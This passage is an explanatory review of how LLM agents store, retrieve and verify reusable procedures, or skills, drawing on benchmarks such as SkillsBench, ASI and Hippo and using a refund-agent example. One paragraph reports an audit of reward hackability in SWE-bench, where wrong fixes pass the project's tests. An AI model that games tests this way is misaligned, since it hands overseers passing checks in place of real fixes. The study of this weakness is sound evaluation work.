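Here *r* measures how closely the procedure's description matches the present situation, and *q* is the share of its past failures that occurred in similar situations. *R* is the value of a success and *C* is the penalty for a failure. The bonus is meant to encourage the agent to try procedures with few recorded uses. If no procedure scores high enough, the model works out the next action itself.

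Forouzandeh and colleagues follow one task, "Put chilled lettuce on the counter", through their system, MACLA. The agent could cool the lettuce in a fridge, a method with 10 successes and 3 failures, or in a freezer, with 4 successes and 6 failures. It chose the fridge. The cooling procedure came from seven runs with potatoes, two with apples and one with a tomato, but it also worked for lettuce because a placeholder had replaced the food's name. MACLA had more difficulty with database queries, because a method written for a customer table contains column names that an order table doesn't have. Stored procedures supplied 51% of the agent's actions in database tasks, compared with 78% in familiar ALFWorld tasks.

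Search by embedding is common, but the evidence that it finds much better procedures is mixed. On the trip-planning tasks, Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 74.6 for common sense with randomly chosen memories, 73.4 with memories whose original requests resembled the new one, and 76.0 with memories matched by keywords. With the other two models, both kinds of matching beat random choice by one to four points.

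Chalef and colleagues decided against embeddings because a skill on the right topic can still have preconditions that the task does not meet. Zep's search first excludes skills that don't fit the agent's tools and environment, then looks for matching words in the names and descriptions of the rest. Chalef and colleagues did not compare this with embedding search. In *TalentRL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model first picks a broad strategy. For example, to find the birthplace of the author whose novel inspired *Blade Runner*, it would choose the strategy of finding the intermediate fact first, which here is the novel. The search then raises the scores of skills associated with that strategy but can still return others.

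### Citing the evidence for each step

A language model can write a plausible step that no agent ever carried out. Zep therefore divides the work between two roles, both filled by language models. The Reflector reads the verified traces and proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one. It must cite recorded events that support each claim, and ordinary code confirms that those events exist. The Curator then reads the events and decides whether they support each claim. Chalef and colleagues separated the roles because checking a claim is a narrower job than writing a procedure, and because the separate verdicts leave a record that a person can inspect.

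The citations in a Zep skill cover more than its steps. The skill also has separate fields for when to use it, when not to, what must be true beforehand, what the agent should see after each step, when to stop, and how to recover from known failures. The Reflector can change one field and leave the others alone, which avoids the loss of detail that earlier researchers had noticed with complete rewrites. A field can stay empty if the traces have no evidence for it.

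Zep accepts a procedure based on only one successful attempt, but on stricter terms. Some tasks are rare, and the agent would otherwise have no procedure while waiting for a second success. The procedure must not contain any identifiers from the original task, and it may apply only to the tools and environments that appear in the trace. It also ranks lower in searches until further successes support it. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of evidence.

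A citation can show that something happened, but not that it will happen again. One skill Zep produced in ALFWorld is for cooling an item, as in the lettuce task. Its instructions are to go to the cooling appliance, where the agent should see "The cooling appliance is closed." Presumably it was closed in the runs behind the skill, so the citation is accurate. But cooling an item doesn't depend on finding the appliance closed, and an agent that relied on this line might hesitate if the appliance were open.

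### Learning from an explanation

Long before language models, researchers had a method that could leave out such accidents. Soar, the architecture that keeps facts, episodes and rules in separate memories, chooses its actions by applying if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal of resolving it. It may have to apply many rules or search through possibilities before it gets a result. Soar then goes back over the rules that led to the result and combines them into a single new rule. The next time the same conditions hold, the new rule applies immediately and prevents the impasse. This is called chunking, and *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes it as "permanent goal-based caching". Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1986), in *Chunking in Soar*, showed that it could also produce macro-operators, sequences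 of steps that a program treats as one.

Suppose the refund agent were a Soar program with two relevant rules. One requires a full refund to return each payment to the card it came from, and the other finds an order's payments in the shop's records. On Monday the program would reach an impasse, apply both rules, and arrive at $20 for the gift card and $40 for the bank card. The new rule would be roughly that if the shop has approved a full refund, the program looks up the payments and sends each one back to its source. The rule would not include the lamp, the damage or the customer's name, because neither original rule used them. It would include "full refund" because the first rule depended on it, so it would not apply when a customer sends back one of two lamps, which is the case `split_refund` gets wrong.

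Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning, in which a program works out why a solution succeeded and keeps only the conditions used in that explanation. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) describes a Soar agent that does this deliberately. A person talks the agent through a task, such as storing an object. After reaching the goal, the agent recalls its starting situation and simulates the same actions, using what it knows about their effects. If the simulation also reaches the goal, chunking turns the successful reasoning into rules.

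An explanation can be wrong. If the shop had written either of the two rules behind the refund rule badly, the refund rule would repeat the error. Soar can also make guesses while it works on a subgoal. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that chunking can then produce inductive as well as deductive learning, so the new rule may generalise beyond what the agent could strictly derive.

Soar uses a new rule after learning it once. ACT-R, another program architecture modelled on human cognition, has to learn the same rule several times before using it. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), researchers who wanted Soar to learn procedures the way people do had to add a similar requirement. If a rule rests on a guess, each further success is some evidence that the guess was right, but repetition doesn't make a rule that follows from correct knowledge any more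 correct.

### Guessing from a few traces

A language model that turns Monday's trace into a procedure has no chain of rules to go back over. It might write "for damaged goods, split the refund between the cards", because the customer's message was mostly about the damage. Or it might require paying the gift card first, only because the agent did so on Monday. Both versions would reproduce Monday's result. The model can also write an explanation, and a good one may help it leave the damage out of the procedure. But Soar builds a rule from the steps of its explanation, whereas a model can give a sound explanation and still write a procedure that doesn't follow from that explanation.

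The model instead has a great deal of general knowledge. Nobody had to give MACLA a rule that "chilled" means the lettuce has to be cooled first. An explanation-based learner would need someone to write down how refrigeration works, and doing the same for websites would be hopeless because every site has its own menus and they keep changing. This is probably the main reason the newer systems accept guesses and then try to catch the bad ones.

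More traces make the guess easier. If the model also sees Tuesday's refund, for an undamaged kettle, it can tell that damage doesn't matter. But the two traces help only with details that differ between them. Both customers returned everything they had bought, so the model can't tell whether the method also works for part of an order. A cautious model would restrict the procedure to full refunds, while a less cautious one would leave out that restriction. Either procedure would handle both the lamp and the kettle correctly.

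## When stored procedures help and when they cost more than they save

The argument for reuse first assumes that a procedure saves more than it costs to make, check, store and find. Suppose the shop spends $7 to have a model write `split_refund` and a person check it. Working out a split refund from scratch costs $0.40 in model calls, and running the program costs $0.05. Each use saves $0.35, so the program pays for itself after 20 refunds.

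This assumes that the program gets refunds right as often as fresh reasoning does. If an extra 2% of refunds go wrong, and each one costs $5 to put right, the failures add $0.10 to the average use. The saving drops to $0.25, and the shop needs 28 refunds to break even. In general,

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{fresh}} - c_{\text{run}} - pL}$$

where *N* is the number of uses needed, *F* is the cost of making and checking the procedure, and the two *c* terms are the costs of reasoning afresh and of running the procedure. The rise in the failure rate is *p*, and *L* is the cost of one failure.

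| Change in failures | Saving per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fewer | $0.45 | 16 |
| None | $0.35 | 20 |
| 2% more | $0.25 | 28 |
| 5% more | $0.10 | 70 |
| 7% more | $0.00 | Never |

The shop can't easily find out which row it is in. To tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 2%, it would need about 1,100 refunds done each way (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold). Running them purely as a test would cost about $500 in model calls, far more than the program cost.

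The number of uses also determines how much checking the shop can afford. If a more careful check raised the total cost from $7 to $100, the shop would need 400 uses, each saving $0.25, to break even. A program that runs 10,000 times would easily reach that, but one that runs once a month would take more than 33 years. The formula also treats each failure as separate, so it understates the damage if the agent builds other procedures on a faulty one.

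### The cost of an unused procedure

Researchers who worked on planning programs ran into a version of this problem in the 1980s. Steven Minton studied PRODIGY, a planner that, like Soar, learned rules by explaining its own successes and failures. A learned rule could spare the planner a useless search. But the planner had to test the rule's conditions again and again, including all the times when the rule turned out not to apply. In papers from 1988 and 1990, Minton defined the value of a rule as

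$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of matching}$$

Minton found that a planner that kept every rule it learned could become slower than one that had learned nothing, because testing the rules took more time than they saved. This became known as the utility problem. PRODIGY addressed it by estimating each rule's utility and discarding rules with negative estimates.

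The refund agent matches a request to a skill by reading the skill descriptions and deciding whether one fits. If one request in fifty needs a split refund, saving $0.25 on that request averages half a cent per request. If reading the description costs more than that per request, the shop loses money even if the program works well. Reading a 100-token description should cost much less, but a rarely used skill may also save much less.

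Zep's experiments show a similar trade-off with current models. In AppWorld, Chalef and colleagues put descriptions of all 62 skills into the agent's opening instructions, which added about 2,300 tokens to every model call. Tokens per completed task rose in seven of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, by as much as 43.5%. In τ³-bench banking, where the agent serves a simulated bank customer and the tasks are much longer, they fell in all eight combinations, by 7.0% to 44.6%. The skills probably saved enough steps on long tasks to offset the tokens added by the descriptions, though the experiments did not isolate the effect of those added tokens. Zep's commercial service searches for skills instead of listing them all, which should reduce token use.

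### Skills written by experts

Most researchers measure completed tasks rather than money. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness, three times with expert-written skills and three times without. Scripts checked the results. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

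In one task, agents had to use US Geological Survey data to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method, and only 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the Survey uses for flood frequency, and gave the function calls for fitting it. With the skill, 68.5% of attempts passed. Across fields, gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models have already learned more of the standard procedures in fields like mathematics and software.

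These averages describe good skills on tasks that need them. The researchers picked skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills fit the tasks too closely. They cite a task about counting flood days with three skills. One explains how to download the water levels, another gives the web address of the flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting the days. SkillsBench bans skills that contain the answer to a particular task, and its contributors had to write skills independently of the benchmark. But a set of skills can follow both rules and still provide a nearly complete solution.

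Even with this selection, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. When Li and colleagues read some of these attempts, they found skills that led the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed, displaced a better approach the agent would have used by itself, or required a tool it could not debug. Long skills also helped little. The two groups with the shortest instructions gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the group with the longest gained 0.7, although that group contained only five tasks.

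### Public skills for programming

*SkillsBench* started from tasks and looked for skills that would help. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 98 public programming skills and had a model write ten tasks for each, set in a real software project. They ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and harness, for 3,920 pairs of runs. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one.

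By the study's statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 tests at the 5% threshold, about five skills would appear to help or harm by chance, so some of those six results may be accidents. Ten tasks per skill are also too few to detect a small benefit, and some of the 92 may well have one.

The largest effects are more convincing because they appeared in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. The agent used the library in all 40 attempts with the skill but in only 20 of the 40 without it. In many of the other 20, it wrote its own code for reading settings, which failed the checks. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

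Another skill shows how correct advice can do harm. The task required four automation files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder, the one where GitHub normally looks for such files. Without the skill, the agent followed the request and passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent copied the template's folder and failed 14 of them. In 39 of the 118 pairs where a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more, the agent with the skill left its files missing or misplaced, which the agent without the skill never did.

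The task descriptions probably account for part of the difference from *SkillsBench*. Each task in *SWE-Skills-Bench* listed the files to change and the conditions the result had to meet, so the request already contained much of what a skill might have added. Models also know software well, but that can't be the whole explanation, because skills added 11.6 points to the software tasks in *SkillsBench*. The *SkillsBench* researchers had kept only tasks on which skills made a difference.

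A skill helps to the extent that it changes what the agent does. One public skill covers Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs. OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.4-mini installed the necessary software in four of ten tasks without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three combinations of harness and model already installed the software nearly every time, and the skill made no reliable difference to them.

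Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, found a similar dependence in the SkillsBench tasks. They tested each of three models in three harnesses, and on 32 of the 87 tasks the same skills helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, since with nine combinations one could easily score lower by luck. But in the records of the attempts, some agents also struggled to carry out a recommended method that other agents managed.

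### Skills that models write for themselves

An expert is expensive, so the break-even point comes much sooner if the agent can write its own skills. In *SkillsBench*, that made the agents worse. Pass rates fell below the no-skill baseline by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own company's harness. Expert skills had raised the same three by 18 to 25 points. (An earlier version of the paper had put the average loss from self-written skills at only 1.3 points.)

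Li and colleagues examined a few of these attempts to find out why. In 10 of 12 attempts with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content can't have affected the result. With Claude, the agent had to write the skill and solve the task in the same run, and in one case it used up the run writing the skill and never produced an answer.

Other self-written skills presented errors as fact. In one task, the agent had to find the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script twice without questioning it, and both answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill for the same task included a warning against assuming millimetres, though the benchmark's check was later changed to accept answers based on that assumption as well.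 The clearest success among the self-written skills wasn't really reuse, because the model had written the skill inside the test environment and listed the exact parts of the app that needed fixing.

The model in this experiment was told to write a skill without solving the task, so it could draw only on its general knowledge and a look at the files. The experiment therefore did not test learning from experience. If the shop had asked the refund agent for a refund procedure before its first refund, the agent would similarly not have known that the payment service rejects a full refund to one card.

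Models write better skills when they work from successful attempts or when the skills have to pass a check. In one experiment by Chalef and colleagues, Zep wrote skills from the verified successes of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on household tasks in ALFWorld. With those skills, the model's success rate in rooms it had not seen rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. In the survey of skill libraries, Li reports that CoEvoSkills, whose models write and revise their own skills, scored 71.1% on SkillsBench tasks with its verifier and 41.1% without it. Li attributes part of ASI's advantage over written skills to the requirement that its functions run successfully first.

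### Repeated tasks and new ones

Zep's main experiments test how well cheaper models repeat a task when given a skill from a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the skills, and GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used them. Chalef and colleagues report gains of 4.5 to 18.8 points across all 26 comparisons, which covered three benchmarks and several levels of reasoning effort.

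These are the vendor's own figures, and the cheaper models attempted the same tasks as the teacher. In the banking benchmark, they gained 17.0 points on tasks the teacher had passed in all four attempts, but only 0.6 on tasks it had never passed. The banking skills also contained the names of hidden tools, which the agent otherwise has to look up in a knowledge base. Part of the gain may therefore come from remembering these names, which are closer to stored facts than to methods.

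AppWorld has three versions of each task with different details, so it can show the effect of small changes to a task. On tasks whose successful trace had gone into a skill, the cheaper models gained 5.9 to 22.2 points. On other versions of the same tasks, they mostly gained almost nothing, with changes of −1.4 to +2.1 points and one exception of +9.0. In an older experiment with enterprise software tasks, the service wrote skills from some of the tasks, and the models attempted 152 others. Four of the combinations showed reliable gains of 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the rest did not.

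The ALFWorld result is more encouraging because the rooms were new, but there are only six types of household task, and the skills covered those types. The gain also depended on the worked example in the prompt. Skills raised the success rate from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt included the same example, of putting an object somewhere. When the example matched the type of task, such as heating something, the model succeeded 74.6% of the time without skills and 82.8% with them. Skills added less in this case because the matching example already provided most of the same help.

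*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark that measures this kind of transfer with 382 workplace tasks across six professional roles and 22 skills. One round of refining the skills improved overall performance by 3.7 to 6.7 points. Some skills worked across tasks and models, while others became tied to one role's routine and stopped helping elsewhere. Skills built from several models' traces transferred to other models better than skills built from any single model's. One plausible reason is that a habit peculiar to one model is less likely to end up in the skill when other models solved the task differently.

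Frequent use is poor evidence that a skill helps. In SkillFlow-Bench, agents create, repair and reuse skills as they work through sequences drawn from 166 tasks. According to Li's survey, agents could use their skills often without benefiting much. The stronger combinations of model and harness kept a few skills and revised them, while weaker ones tended to accumulate many files of little use. Counting calls to `split_refund` would show the shop only that the agent often selects the skill as relevant based on its description.

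### Stronger and weaker models

A skill helps only if it changes what the agent does, so stronger models might be expected to gain less. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme pattern. Its system condenses each past programming run into a four-part document of about 270 tokens, covering where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it tested the fix. When an agent starts on a new bug, it receives the most closely related document. If one of its tests then fails, it also sees the edits from the old run, once.

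Chen and colleagues gave the short documents to five models. The three weakest, which fixed at most 31.3% of the bugs without help, gained 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. The two strongest, which fixed more than 47% without help, lost 2.0 to 9.1 points in every version of the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 47.5% to 39.4% with the full system. The losses remained when the researchers supplied the document labeled as correct in the benchmark, so bad search results do not explain them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the old solution displaces the reasoning of a model that would have found the fault by itself. They ran each model only once on 99 tasks, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

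Model strength alone can't explain the losses, because Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points from expert skills in *SkillsBench*, while the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, at 4.1 points. The difference is probably in what the procedures contained. An expert's skill for flood statistics specifies which method to use, a choice that even a strong model often gets wrong. A record of how a weaker agent fixed a different bug in the same project may add little to what a strong model would work out, and still bias it towards the old fix. A weak model has more to learn from either kind of procedure but may not be able to carry it out.

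In the same study, over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system raised the share of bugs fixed from 24.9% to 27.6%, a difference that could be chance, and cut the cost of each task by 17%, counting tokens by their price. The saving depended on the short format. When the agent received the full transcript of the right past run, it fixed 24 of 99 bugs, against 23 without any memory, and the cost rose by 70%. Full traces had beaten summaries on household tasks in the *Memp* experiment, but those traces are short. A programming transcript runs to about 100,000 tokens, most of them about ideas that didn't work.

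### Finding the right skill in a large library

Most of the experiments so far gave the agent a suitable skill or a short list of them. Liu and colleagues made the search for skills progressively harder, using 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 completed the tasks.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
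| Expert skills, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4% |
| Expert skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% |
| Expert skills mixed with unrelated or loosely related ones | 43.5% |
| Five skills that the agent found in the collection, with the expert skills included in it | 40.1% |
| Five skills that the agent found in the collection, without the expert skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

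A gain of 20 points shrank to 3. Two weaker models ended up scoring slightly lower with skills than without them. Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8%, and Qwen3.5 fell from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weaker model is more likely to follow an unhelpful skill than to ignore it.

Much of the loss occurred before any search. Even when the expert skills were immediately available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of attempts, and in 31% when other skills were available too. Loading more skills didn't always help. Kimi loaded them far more readily, but telling it to load every expert skill barely changed its pass rate.

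The search also missed many of the expert skills. With the best method, in which the agent tried several queries and read the candidates, the top five results contained 65.5% of the expert skills. When the agent could search only by keywords, they contained 26.6%. This is some evidence against matching words instead of embeddings, as Zep does, although Zep searches a much smaller library and filters it first.

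A skill can also be relevant without being useful. For a split refund, a long guide to returns policy might rank first by relevance but not cover how to divide a payment. Cheng and colleagues compared several published skills for each of 23 tasks. In 23% of cases, a skill lower in the relevance ranking worked better than the first. When they ranked the same skills by whether each supported the operations the task required, such as reading a particular file type or checking a total, the pass rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 to 5.80 points.

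Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how well models choose a skill, separately from how well they use it. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a list of 5 to 200 invented skills and a request that matched exactly one of them. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but their accuracy then fell steadily, to about 20% with 200.

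Similar descriptions seem to cause much of this. Both models were always right with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 30 points when the 20 skills were ten similar pairs, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them. A library that grows by storing slight variations of old procedures is therefore harder to search than its size suggests. The shop could help its agent by describing `split_refund` as "refund an order paid with both a gift card and a bank card" instead of "process refunds".

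Yubo Li's survey reports a milder decline for this study, from 92% accuracy at 64 skills to 78% at 128 and 64% at 256. Those numbers don't match the study's own results, which stop at 200 skills and are much lower. Neither set of numbers is a good guide to today's limit, since both models date from 2024. Zep's more recent models had 62 skills in view in AppWorld and still improved. The survey does find wider support for the idea that a flat list works less well as it grows. Developers can organise skills into categories, so that the agent makes a few small choices instead of one large one, or have a model compare the full text of the best candidates.

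Systems can also remove skills. On a trip-planning benchmark, a system called AutoRefine passed 35.6% of tasks when it regularly merged and deleted skills. Without that maintenance, its library grew to 4.5 times the size and its pass rate fell to 31.1%, according to the same survey.

Another remedy is to adapt the skills after finding them. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 explore each new task, then rewrite the skills it had found to suit that task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, search and rewriting together raised the pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Rewriting helped less when the collection contained nothing relevant. The agent also has to rewrite the skills again for every task, which takes some of the effort that a stored procedure was supposed to save.

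## Checking a procedure by running it

A stored procedure saves money only if its results are right, and the main evidence for that is the check it passed. The argument for reuse therefore assumes that the check would have caught the errors that matter. Developers usually check a new procedure by running it, by asking a language model about the result, or both. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 systems by the check a new skill must pass: a formal method, a unit test, a model's judgment, a person's approval, or none.

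### What each check can detect

The table applies five common checks to `split_refund`, the program that sends each part of a refund back to the card it came from.

| Check | What the shop does | An error it would catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs the program on an order with a known answer, $20 and $40 | All $60 goes to the gift card | A customer returns one of two lamps and gets a refund for both, if no test order is a partial return |
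| Replay of the original task | Does Monday's refund again, this time with the program | The program crashes | Anything that depends on a detail Monday's order didn't have |
| Held-out tasks | Tries ten refunds that played no part in writing the program | A rule that fits only the lamp order | A kind of order too rare to appear among the ten |
| Simulated inputs | Runs the program on invented orders with a fake payment service | A missing input or a wrong sum | The real service reports cents, while the fake one reports dollars |
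| Model as judge | Asks a model to read the record and decide whether the refund was right | A clear mismatch between request and result | A plausible mistake, or one that the record doesn't show |

The weakest check is whether the code runs without an error. *SkillFoundry* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on six scientific datasets, with and without skills from its library. The agent's code ran successfully every time in both conditions, but by the benchmark's scoring only 61.2% of its answers were right without the skills and 66.7% with them. In another experiment, an agent without a skill often left out the setting that filters the data when it used the genetics tool scDRS. The tool still produced results, but it scored noisy genes along with the useful ones.

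Unit tests are stricter, but even those from real software projects can pass wrong code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs and each fix is checked with the project's own tests. For 28.5% of the tasks, Rajan's method produced a wrong fix that passed. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored 14 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Some of the extra passes are probably wrong fixes, though the tasks could also be easier in ways that the ratings missed.

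### ASI's admission check

ASI, the system that turns finished web tasks into Python functions, has one of the more careful checks based on a replay. The obvious test would be to give the agent the same task again with the new functions available. But Wang and colleagues found that the agent often didn't use them, in which case its success would say nothing about the functions. They therefore construct a run in which the agent has to use them. For the task of finding how many reviews contain the word "satisfied", it works as follows:

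1. A model rewrites the original trace so that it calls the new functions. The clicks on "Marketing" and "All Reviews" become a call to `open_marketing_reviews`, and the typing and searching become a call to `search_reviews`.
2. ASI deletes any ordinary actions after the last of these calls. Here it deletes the message that sends the answer, "2", to the user.
3. The harness runs the shortened trace on the website. The agent takes over from the page it has reached and tries to finish the task.
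4. ASI accepts the functions if a model judges that the agent solved the task, the run called at least one new function, and every such call changed the page. Only the functions that the run called enter the library.

Without the second step, the run would send the right answer even if both functions had opened the wrong pages. The requirement that the page change catches a function that clicks on nothing, but it also seems to exclude useful functions that only read the page, such as one that adds up the prices on it.

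A bad function can still pass, because the agent can keep acting after the function calls until it reaches the step limit. If `open_marketing_reviews` had opened the wrong menu, the agent could have found the reviews by itself and given the right answer, and the run would have met all three conditions. The replay also uses the same website and search word as the original task, so it can't show whether a search for "disappointed" would work.

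The judge is again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the functions. Even so, ASI's functions passed the check in only 15.6% of turns. Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that stores procedures as text and doesn't run them, added new procedures in 31.4% of turns.

### What the check adds

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on later work using WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. The benchmark's own program checked whether each attempt succeeded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 32.7% of tasks without learning anything, 36.3% with text procedures and 40.4% with ASI.

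The paper reports these results as improvements of 23.5% and 11.3%, which are relative gains (40.4 is 23.5% more than 32.7). ASI scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the agent without learning and 4.1 points higher than the one with text procedures, or about 63 and 33 more tasks.

ASI's advantage over the text method could come from checking procedures by running them, from giving the agent programs to call instead of text to read, or both. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two on the shopping site.

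| What the agent receives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Unchecked procedures, as text to read | 32.6% |
| Checked procedures, as programs to read | 36.4% |
| Checked procedures, as text to read | 39.0% |
| Checked procedures, as programs to call | 40.1% |

Calling the programs was only 1.1 points better than reading the same procedures as text, while checked text was 6.4 points better than unchecked text. The check seems to matter more than the program form. But part of the 6.4 points may come from tidier writing, because the checked text began as short, single-purpose functions, while some of the unchecked text mixed separate jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list.

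The differences are also small in absolute terms. The shopping site has 187 tasks, so 6.4 points is about 12 tasks and 1.1 points is about two. The paper's main results give the text method 34.8% on this site, while 32.6% is the score of the agent without any learning. Measured from 34.8%, the benefit of checking drops to 4.2 points.

### Voyager's critic

Models were already approving procedures in 2023. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, made up its tasks as it played, so its developers, a different Wang and colleagues, couldn't write a test for each one in advance and relied on GPT-4's verdict. In this role as critic, GPT-4 saw the task and the agent's current state, such as the items the agent was carrying. If the program had failed, it also suggested what to do differently. (Badhe and colleagues and Li both classify this check as a unit test in their surveys, although its verdict comes from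 a model.)

When the developers removed the critic, Voyager discovered 73% fewer items, a larger loss than from removing either of the other kinds of feedback. But this drop doesn't measure how well the critic kept bad programs out of the library, because the critic also determined when the agent moved on to a new task and gave advice that helped the agent repair failed programs.

The critic could reject a program that worked, because it sometimes didn't recognise spider string, which spiders drop when they die, as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. It also couldn't assess buildings properly, because GPT-4's interface accepted only text at the time, so a person had to look at them and describe what was wrong. Similarly, a model can't properly judge a refund if the record contains the agent's message to the customer but not the payment service's reply.

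### What a judge lets through

Even a fairly good judge can admit many unsound procedures. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate procedures and half of them are sound. If the judge accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, the library will contain 45 sound procedures and 15 unsound ones, so a quarter of its procedures will be unsound.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the candidates, even if the judge stays the same:

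| Sound candidates out of 100 | Sound ones admitted | Unsound ones admitted | Unsound share of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 18 | 24 | 57% |

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. In the middle case, if the second judge is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, 40.5 sound and 4.5 unsound procedures remain on average, which reduces the unsound share to 10%. But a second copy of the same model will probably miss the same mistakes, so the share would stay close to 25%.

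Judges in published systems vary widely in accuracy. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of an earlier memory system, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 72.7% accurate at predicting whether an agent had succeeded on WebArena's shopping tasks. If such a judge made both kinds of error equally often and half the candidates were sound, about 27% of the procedures it admitted would be unsound. *Hippo*'s own judge agreed with human reviewers on 183 of 194 traces (94.3%). However, its job was to decide whether a successful attempt had deserved to succeed, and it could see the official result and an answer key that a judge in a real shop wouldn't have.

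### How much a run of passes proves

With unit tests, someone has to decide how many are enough. If a program fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If `split_refund` passes all 40 of the finance team's test orders, its failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%, or 750 wrong refunds in 10,000. To lower the bound to 1%, the team would need 300 passes without a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, 3,000.

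The bound holds only if the test orders resemble future orders, as they would if the team picked them at random from the orders the program will handle. All 40 test orders were for full refunds. If 5% of requests are for partial returns and the program gets those wrong, it will make 500 mistakes in 10,000 refunds. Another 4,000 tests on full refunds would lower the calculated bound below 0.1% but would not reveal the problem.

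ASI's replay is a single test, which is too few for the approximation. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, which is almost no information. The test task also isn't randomly chosen, because ASI wrote the functions from that same task. The replay is still useful because badly broken code tends to fail on its first run.

The calculation ignores the program's code, which a tester can often read. Someone who reads `split_refund` could choose one order for each path through the code: gift card only, bank card only, both cards, and a partial return. Those four tests may find more errors than 40 random ones, but they wouldn't support a claim about the failure rate, and they depend on the tester thinking of partial returns.

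### Right answers for the wrong reason

Song and colleagues describe a lesson that came from a correct answer and then caused 24 failures. It was written by an early version of Hippo, a memory system that compares several attempts at a task and writes a lesson for later ones. In that version, the model that wrote the lessons could see the correct answers. One task on WebArena's GitLab site asked for repositories with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A", and the lesson advised the agent to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold.

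The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" to each, although the correct answers named repositories. It failed all three tasks in all eight attempts.

The lesson is accurate, but it doesn't explain how to find out whether any repository exceeds the threshold. Trying the lesson on any of the three related tasks would have revealed this fault, but replaying the original task would not have, because "N/A" was the correct answer there.

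A later version of Hippo wrote a better lesson, which told the agent to open its own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks and at a fourth. By then, Song and colleagues had stopped Hippo from learning from lucky successes and had stopped showing the correct answer to the model that wrote the lessons. We can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

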